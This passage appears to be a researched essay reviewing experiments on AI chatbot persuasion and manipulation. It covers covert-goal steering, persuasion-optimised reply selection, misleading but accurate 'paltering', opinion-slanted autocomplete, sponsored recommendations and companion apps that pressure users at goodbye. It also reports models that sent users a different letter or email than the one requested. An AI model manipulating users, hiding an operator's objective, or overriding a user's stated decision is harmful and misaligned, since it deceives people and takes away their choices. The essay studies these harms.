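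The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that similar experiments moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. The effects were also in double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters may have had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris than about a measure they had rarely discussed. A shift of a few points on a preference scale may not change a vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 24 still prefers the same candidate.

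*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that Lin's team compared 27 rhetorical strategies and found that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. About a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues expected that a model's ability to produce relevant facts almost instantly could make it more persuasive than even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported such an advantage.

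### Training a model to be more persuasive

If instructions aren't enough, an operator can train a model for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first, fine-tuning models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, made no reliable difference to persuasion.

The second method worked better. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's belief. During a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the user saw only the one the predictor scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-weight models. A small Llama model that had moved people by about 6 points now moved them by about 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

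The method does not alter the persuading model, so a company that only rents a model could use it. Hackenburg and colleagues tried it on several commercial models, but gained only about 0.6 points on average. They suggest that these models' candidate replies were too alike for choosing among them to matter much. An operator who could collect thousands of before-and-after ratings would therefore gain most by starting from a cheap open-weight model, which also has fewer safeguards to get round.

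Model size mattered less than training. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. But the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI had changed the later rounds of training, but outsiders do not know how.

The researchers picked the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, training, instruction and use of personal data. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

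### The cost in accuracy

Those 500 conversations averaged 22 checkable claims each, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate, so a participant would have read six or seven inaccurate claims. Across all the conversations, 19% of claims were inaccurate.

Accuracy fell in several of the conditions that raised persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness lowered the accuracy of open-weight models by about two percentage points. In Lin's experiments, the models were told to stay factual and most of their claims were accurate, but models supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than models supporting left-leaning ones.

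The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. They conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of producing so many claims. The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

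Costello and colleagues tested the role of falsehood more directly. In four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
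|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

With the first two versions, the model could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it. OpenAI's safeguards made no noticeable difference, but a simple instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left the model almost as good at arguing against the theories. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not, often because it argued against the theory as it set out the facts.

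This result seems to conflict with the finding that fabrication added nothing, but the difference in subject matter probably explains it. Someone arguing for or against a tax can find plenty of true facts, so lies add little, whereas few true facts support the claim that the government controls people with chemtrails. An operator steering users towards an ordinary product or policy would probably lose little persuasive power by requiring the chatbot to be accurate.

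Accurate claims can also mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the conspiracy theories still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. The models used suggestive facts and left out the context, a tactic the researchers call "paltering". A fact-checker checking each claim in such a conversation might find no errors.

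The fourth experiment tested four leading models of early 2026 and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to argue for the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently train a model to refuse this kind of work, but three of the four had not done so.

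People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference. When the misled participants learned in a second conversation what had been false, their belief fell below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and covered every false claim, and an operator with a hidden objective would have no reason to provide one.

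### Tailoring arguments to a profile

Personalisation made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, despite a common fear that chatbots will learn someone's personality and choose the argument that suits it. The researchers gave some of their models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In later experiments they added nine items, including age, education and party, and used these in training as well. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

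Other researchers have found larger benefits from tailoring. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages that generative AI tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human debaters only when it received personal data about its opponent. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

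The disagreement is partly about what counts as personalisation. Matz's team matched messages to psychological traits, whereas Hackenburg's models received mostly opinions and demographic facts. The comparison also differs, because even a model without a profile can answer the user's objections in a conversation. A profile therefore has less to add than it would to a one-off message. The 0.43 points measure the value of personal data beyond what the user reveals while talking.

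Salvi and colleagues point out that targeting can only help if different groups respond differently to the same message. Researchers dispute how much they do. If the same few facts about pensions persuade most people, knowing who is an extrovert is of little use. The Hackenburg experiments were large and wide-ranging, so their small estimate is the best available for short political conversations. They did not test a chatbot that could draw on months of a user's private conversations.

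### Why an operator would hide the goal

Most of these experiments did not hide the attempt to persuade. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds (Nature Asia, 2025). An operator selling a product would usually prefer that users did not know, and there is some evidence that this preference is rational.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes three-round conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when participants had reason to think it was politically biased. Knowing that the speaker is a machine seems to matter much less. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a doubtful belief with a model that the researchers introduced as either an AI tool or a human expert, and it was about equally persuasive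 either way. A label saying "this is an AI" may therefore do little to protect users, because they would need to know whose interests the chatbot serves.

### Google DeepMind's test of covert goals

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues), an experiment on models with a goal that users did not know about. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The paper distinguishes propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or actions change.

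The experiment had three conditions. Under explicit steering, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the second condition, it had the covert goal without those cues, and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group turned over information cards instead of talking to a model, and the cards also favoured one side.

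Each participant discussed one of three subjects with the model. In public policy, the model argued for or against a national policy. In finance, it promoted either a safe or a risky fund to people dividing an imaginary $1,000 between the two. In health, it promoted one of two invented supplements. After giving their final opinion, participants could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also give up part of a bonus payment to donate, invest or try the supplement. Participants did not learn until the end that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

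The researchers measured two kinds of belief change. When the model argued for a policy, someone who moved from 60 to 90 had strengthened their belief, and someone who moved from 40 to above 50 had flipped it.

Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering, and in 8.8% when the chatbot had only a covert goal and no instruction to use such cues.

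This large difference in tactics often made no detectable difference to the outcome. In public policy, both versions of the model were better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, flipping them and getting people to sign petitions, with no significant difference between the two versions. In finance, both were better than the cards at flipping beliefs and getting people to invest their bonus, again with no significant difference. However, explicit steering was better at strengthening beliefs about the funds.

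In health, people who talked to the version with only a covert goal were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. Explicit steering flipped more beliefs than either. Akbulut and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the weak results. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, so the model was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

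Results for India differed from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US were mostly similar. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, even though their beliefs strengthened less. Because these tests combined the experimental conditions, they show that the countries responded differently to the task, but not whether people in one country are more open to manipulation by a chatbot.

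Some cues may make people harder to persuade. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and raising doubts about the user's surroundings correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal. The model may have used fear or guilt because a user was already resisting.

The experiment shows that counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to estimate a chatbot's influence. An operator could give a model a one-line goal, forbid it to lie, and still move people on policy and finance questions more than one-sided written material does. The experiment does not show that manipulative tactics are harmless. The two conditions may differ even though it found no difference, and the model with only a covert goal still used some of the tactics. The experiment also counted any movement towards the model's goal as success, including movement that good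 arguments produced.

### Giving a model a goal or teaching it tactics

An earlier, smaller experiment compared a hidden goal with taught tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people a series of imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase such as a fitness tracker, one harmful option had unusually attractive terms but almost no reviews and might not exist, another exceeded the budget, and the third was cheap at first but needed a subscription. For an emotional problem, the harmful options were avoiding it, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself.

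Participants rated all four options, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version was neutral and tried to help. A second had a hidden objective. Its prompt assigned 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third had the same objective and a list of established psychological tactics. All three received the participant's personality scores, so the experiment could not show whether the scores helped.

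For purchases, the odds that people ended up rating the hidden target above the good option were 5.24 times as high with the hidden objective as with the neutral version, and 7.96 times as high with the tactics added. For emotional problems, the figures were 5.52 and 5.71. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 10% of the neutral group had preferred the target for purchases, the share would have been about 37% with the hidden objective and 47% with the tactics added.

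Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the list of tactics helped overall. Their study had 233 people in six groups, about 39 in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, especially for purchases. The much larger DeepMind experiment makes their interpretation more credible. A capable model given a goal can apparently work out how to pursue it, so the operator doesn't need to know any psychology.

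The decisions were hypothetical and the user's question was written in advance, so participants were judging someone else's problem and had nothing at stake. University of Bayreuth (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on investment choices, in which biased AI advice could dissuade even people who would have chosen the best option on their own. The Bayreuth economists conclude that disclosing the use of AI is not enough, because the objective behind it is what matters.

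### From changed minds to actions

Most operators want users to do something, such as buy, sign or vote. Researchers had mostly measured attitudes, assuming that whatever changes minds will also change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK.

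A model tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required them to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversation, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised donations to the organisation by about eight pence per person.

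The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero. An instruction to give information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The gain was 21.2 points for helping people plan when and how they would act, and 23.7 for letting the model mix all the strategies.

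These correlations compare strategies rather than people, so they do not show that someone whose mind has changed is no more likely to act. All eight strategies also worked fairly well, and signing varied so little between them that a real relationship would be hard to detect. But the results are a good reason not to judge how well a tactic produces action by how much it changes attitudes, as much of the earlier research would lead an operator or regulator to do.

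Part of the explanation may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. A chatbot designed to change what people do could therefore succeed without changing their opinions. Costello and colleagues found another gap between belief and behaviour in their fourth experiment. Participants whose belief in a conspiracy theory had risen were not much more willing to post in its favour, while those the model had argued out of a theory became much less willing to promote it.

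### The limits of paid conversations

All of these experiments recruited people to talk to a chatbot, and most paid them for it. Outside a survey, a user bored by a list of facts about pensions will change the subject or close the window. In the British experiments on political attitudes, participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, yet they continued for seven on average. But they had set aside the time, and nobody else was competing for their attention.

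The number of people who have the conversation matters as much as its effect on each of them. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one user in twenty has it, the average shift across all users is half a point. The field experiment on universal basic income showed that many people who use a persuasive chatbot for their own purposes may go weeks without coming across its message.

This problem is greatest in politics, which many people seldom discuss with a chatbot. Someone who asks which fund to buy or which supplement to take has started the conversation themselves and wants to reach a decision, so nobody has to pay them to stay attentive. But their money or health is at stake, and the experiments cannot show whether that would make them harder to steer or only more eager for advice.

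## Steering by selection, suggestion and sponsorship

A chatbot can also steer people without arguing for anything. Every reply includes some options and facts and leaves out others, puts one of them first, and describes some more warmly than the rest. Many products also offer to write the user's next sentence. An operator can steer users this way without waiting for them to raise a subject or sit through an argument, because the steering is part of the help they asked for.

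### A mortgage answer with something missing

Suppose a user in Britain asks a chatbot to find a £300,000 mortgage over 30 years, and mentions that they expect to sell the house and move abroad in about three years. One lender charges 5.0% interest and pays the chatbot's operator a commission. Another charges 5.2% and pays no commission. Both rates are fixed for five years, but the first lender charges anyone who repays the loan within that time 3% of the outstanding debt, while the second has no such charge.

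The chatbot replies that the first loan has the lower rate and would cost £1,610 a month, and that the payments can't rise for five years. It says the second would cost £37 a month more. It then offers to list the documents the user will need to apply for the first.

All of this is true, but after three years the user would have saved about £1,300 in payments and would owe a charge of roughly £8,600. The chatbot left out the charge, which was the most important fact for someone planning to leave. It also put the sponsored loan first, compared the two loans on monthly cost, which was lower for the sponsored one, and made applying for it the obvious next step. The user could only notice the omission if they already knew that lenders make such charges.

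### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

Autocomplete can put text that the operator has steered into the user's own writing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested text in grey whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. The researchers had told the model to argue either that social media was good for society or that it was bad, and hid this instruction from the writers.

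With only one instruction at the start, the model continued in the participants' direction when they argued strongly against the intended side. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, and 86% of the full sentences the model suggested then supported the intended side.

People with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. They wrote 63% of their sentences without help from the model and accepted only 11.5% whole, so they were not just pressing the accept key to finish sooner. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The two assistants shifted attitudes by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations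 (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), which are both small effects.

Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted.

Jakesch and colleagues had not asked participants for their opinions before the writing task, so they could compare groups but could not measure how any one person's opinion changed. Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, addressed this in a larger study, which appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants.

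In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some were shown autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, about 24 words long, that favoured the tests. Others read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and a control group had neither. The autocomplete group's attitudes ended up more favourable to the tests than the control group's, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

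About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words. Dolan writes that attitudes shifted even among these people. Williams-Ceci writes more cautiously that attitudes shifted "even including" them, so seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. Participants' opinions shifted towards the suggestions, while the control group's did not. Most thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most denied the assistant had influenced them. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, calls this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

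Warning people about the bias, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that warnings of political bias did weaken ChatGPT's influence. The stronger of the two warnings also slightly lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots.

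One possible explanation is that people can discount a speaker they distrust, but a sentence they have just written feels like their own. Psychologists have long found that people partly infer their opinions from what they have said or done. But Williams-Ceci says the experiments could not establish why attitudes shifted, and suggests other explanations, including that writing makes one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The researchers also did not test whether the effect lasts. They built the writing tools themselves, so the results show what an operator could do with an email program's autocomplete but are not evidence that any company has done it.

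### Assistants that carry out a decision

Sometimes the user has already decided and only wants the assistant to act. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested whether an assistant's reply could change what 360 Americans did after making a decision. In the scenario, they put $10,000 into a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. Sixteen days later in the story, the startup's main backer pulled out $6,000. All participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment.

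Yang had scripted the assistant's replies. For one group, the assistant wrote the cancellation. For another, it produced without comment a letter that only suspended the investment. For three more, it reopened the decision or openly resisted before writing anything. For the last, it first asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view.

Of the 60 people who received the wrong letter, 45 sent it and seven sent a cancellation. In total, 87% sent something, almost the same share as in the group that got what it asked for, so anyone measuring completed tasks would have seen no problem. Recipients of the wrong letter rated the assistant no higher on trying to change their minds than recipients of the right letter did. Asked afterwards what they wanted, 34 of the 45 said suspension and 11 still said cancellation. Yang could not tell whether the 34 had noticed the change and accepted it,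 or had adjusted their wishes to fit the letter they had sent.

In the three groups where the assistant openly resisted, between 47% and 60% of people sent a letter, compared with 88% when it complied, but every letter they sent was a real cancellation. Even asking permission to give an opinion reduced the share who sent a letter to 61%.

Fewer than 75% of participants would probably have sent the substitute if real money had been involved. Participants could approve the letter, ask for changes or hold it back, but could not edit it themselves. Many were also undecided. Even when the assistant complied at once, 43% later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it.

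Yang studies assistants that overrule users because of what they have learned about them from earlier exchanges, with no sponsor involved. In another part of the study, six models discussed a company's planned stock market listing with a simulated founder for ten turns. The founder then decided to stay private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 replies, nine provided the email as requested, 45 withheld it, and 36 were emails that announced a pause or delay instead. Nobody had told the models to withhold the email or change its message.

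An operator with a stake in the outcome could give that instruction. A subscription service's assistant might respond to "cancel my membership" by drafting a request to pause it, and Yang's results suggest that many people would send it. An assistant that kept asking users whether they were sure would work more like Amazon's three-page cancellation process, and users would at least see the obstruction.

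### Experiments on sponsored recommendations

Most chatbots will favour a sponsor if the operator asks. Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it, according to *Just Ask for a Table*, a 2026 replication study. The replication confirmed the pattern on open-weight models, and also found that a short request from the user for a table could cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold. A table presumably makes it harder to leave out the price, or in our example the exit charge.

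*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how such recommendations affect people. In the experiment, 2,012 American e-book readers searched a catalogue of 5,495 books and chose one that they believed they would receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. One group used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. The rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

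Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
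| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first, whether on a search page or in a chat, did little to make people choose them more often than the 20% expected by chance. The increase came mainly from what the model wrote about the books.

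The model usually wrote more about the sponsored books, by an average of 67 words when told to persuade, and almost always praised them. But the two features most strongly associated with users choosing a sponsored book were ways of putting them off the others. The model attached caveats to the other books, or described them flatly and gave no reason to be interested. Tailoring the pitch to the user came third. The model rarely made things up. These associations may not be causal, because the model chose its own tactics and may have hedged more about the other books when users were already leaning towards a sponsored one. They do fit the mortgage example, where the sponsored loan needed no exaggeration.

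Concealing the steering made it less effective. When a model was told to hide its purpose, it described the other books much more fully, and a third fewer people chose a sponsored one. Its influence was still substantial, as 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% of the people in that group noticed any bias. An operator would have to trade influence against the risk of exposure.

The warning and the labels together lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people, so this comparison is a little less secure than the others. They attribute the weak effect to people seeing the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. Those people would know that someone had paid for a book's place in the list,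 but would still read the enthusiastic paragraph beside it as the chatbot's honest opinion.

Salvi and colleagues also tested how much people valued the book they chose by offering them $1 instead. Steered participants kept the book about as often as everyone else, which the researchers take as evidence of real conviction. I would put less weight on this result, because 61% to 70% of people in each group preferred the dollar, though the books cost $7.40 on average. People who put such a low value on the books had little reason to resist being steered.

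After learning which books were sponsored, participants could reconsider whether to keep the book or take the dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about five points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, and hardly at all in the search group. About a third had kept the book at first, so roughly one in seven of them gave it up. People seem to mind hidden sponsorship more in a chatbot than on a search page, even though the chat groups had rated the experience more highly before they knew.

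The experiment may overstate a sponsor's influence, because a poor choice of e-book matters little and people might check a mortgage or a medicine more carefully. It may also understate that influence, because the chatbot picked sponsored books at random from the five closest matches to each request, whereas a real advertiser would pay to reach the readers most likely to buy.

### Advertising at OpenAI and Google

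OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test was limited to logged-in adults on the free tier and Go, the cheapest paid tier, and free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer daily messages. By late October the company was offering ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. It had reached $1 billion in annualised advertising revenue by the end of August.

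OpenAI has loosened its rules on what advertisers may promote in ChatGPT. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that the company had changed them four times since March. The rules now allow some ads for health and finance, where bad advice can be especially harmful.

OpenAI promises that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes two separate systems. One writes the reply. The other turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads, and uses a language model to suggest candidate ads based on the chat.

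If it works as described, this arrangement rules out the method in the e-book experiment, where the same model gave the advice and promoted the product. But OpenAI still earns more when people have conversations that advertisers will pay to appear beside, and a company could train a model to encourage such conversations without showing it any ads. Separating the two systems would not prevent this, though nothing in OpenAI's account of its system suggests that the company does it.

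In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that a business pays for and that users reach by clicking an ad. Users know they have clicked an ad, so the sponsor's interest is clear, but the e-book experiment suggests that this knowledge may not weaken the agent's influence much.

Google has tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company is also preparing ads for Gemini, its main chatbot. The December 2026 listing is for an engineering director at Google DeepMind, who would use context from several messages to match people with ads. Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the advertising work in the description.

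### The objection that every answer selects

Every chatbot has to leave options out, so omission alone does not make one dark. A chatbot cannot list every mortgage on the market, for example, and it has to put one of those it does list first. Selections also vary when nobody has paid for them. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit based on 117 shopping questions from real users, notes that the same request can return different products when someone repeats it.

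A selection is dark when it serves an undisclosed interest that the user would want to know about. A chatbot on a bank's website that recommends only the bank's own loans serves the bank, but customers can see whose website they are on. A chatbot that silently leaves out lenders who don't operate in the user's country does so for the user's benefit. The mortgage chatbot is different because it is presented as a general adviser while a lender pays for the recommendation. A user who knew about the commission would have a reason to ask what else the loan involved.

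The weakness of this test is that nobody can observe what users would have wanted to know. The e-book experiment gives a rough indication, since some people gave up their book when they learned it was sponsored, though most kept it. But the number who changed their minds probably underestimates how many wanted to know, because someone can want to know about a payment and still make the same choice. Asking people beforehand which payments they would want to hear about would be more direct.

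The test also concerns the operator's purpose, not the strength of the chatbot's influence. Clearly labelled persuasion would pass, although more than half of the people in the labelled group chose a sponsored book. A writing assistant that picked up a political slant from its training text by accident would also pass, even if it moved opinions as far as the one in the *Science Advances* study. Neither serves a hidden interest, though there may be other good reasons to object to both.

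## Emotional bonds and pressure to stay

A user who is bored or annoyed can close a chatbot and open another, and any steering then stops. A chatbot the user has grown fond of is harder to leave, and an operator can use that fondness to lengthen visits, sell subscriptions or keep people coming back. Companion apps sell the relationship openly, and Replika advertises itself as "the AI companion who cares". Users may still not know how the app uses the relationship, for example when they try to log off.

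### How people become attached

Psychologists call a one-sided bond with a performer or fictional character *parasocial*. The term originally described television audiences, but a chatbot can reply, ask questions and, if it has a memory, bring up last week's conversation. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people form bonds with chatbots. Human-like cues such as a name, a personality and sympathetic language lead people to respond socially, even when they know they are talking to a machine. The bond then deepens as users share personal things, as it does between people, and users often tell chatbots things they would not tell another person.

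Suppose a user mentions dreading a meeting at work. A chatbot built to form a bond might reply that it gets nervous too, ask what the user is afraid of, and ask the next evening how the meeting went. The chatbot has never been nervous, but the claim invites the user to say more. After a few months of such conversations, a user who switched to another chatbot would have to explain everything again.

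Hwang and colleagues also gave 110 people who already had AI companions a plain chatbot to talk to once a week for four weeks. From the third week, the way participants saw the chatbot began to move closer to the way they saw their own companions. People who aren't used to having an AI companion might not warm to a plain chatbot so quickly.

Users may also feel that the chatbot needs them. In a working paper introduced in the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that people care for AI companions as well as becoming attached to them. If so, saying it is lonely is a sensible tactic for a companion designed to keep users from leaving.

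### Replies to "goodbye"

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which lets the app detect that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. More than half of the longest conversations included a farewell.

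The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps replied to a goodbye. In 200 chats per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app that sold no premium extras at the time and is run by a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and would be 31% with it included.

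The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some companion chatbots said the user was hurting them by going, demanded an answer to a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. Others role-played holding the user back, and a few carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to "Jessie", a companion they had built, and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative message taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once by pressing a button or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows results from both experiments.

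| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
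| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than a neutral farewell did. The "14-fold" increase in the paper's abstract refers to the number of messages, though the averages in the table give a ratio nearer 16. Almost nobody kept writing after a neutral farewell, so the increase starts from a very low base. Even the best tactic kept people for less than an extra minute and a half, so an operator would profit mainly by using it at many goodbyes.

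De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Guilt had no explanatory role either, but participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A user who has confided in a companion for a year might react differently to "I need you".

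Politeness also seems to have kept people in the chat. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written back after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of these, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of participants answered politely. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

The missing-out tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It also carried the least risk for the operator. Participants rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, but only the needy, demanding and controlling replies made them more likely to say they would quit. An operator who watched cancellations and complaints would therefore have little reason to drop the missing-out message. These intentions to quit are hypothetical, since participants had read a single exchange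 with a fictional app. Recognising the manipulation may offer some defence. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an event notice for a talk by De Freitas, people who perceived manipulative intent were less inclined to stay in the conversation out of curiosity.

The audit does not show that any company designed these replies. The contrast with Flourish and the speed with which the tactics appeared are consistent with deliberate design, but a model trained to prolong conversations could have learned the tactics without being told to use them. Character.ai also hosts millions of characters created by users, some of whom may have wanted a clingy character. De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the behaviour came from and whether designers knew how common it was.

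### Liking and wanting over a month

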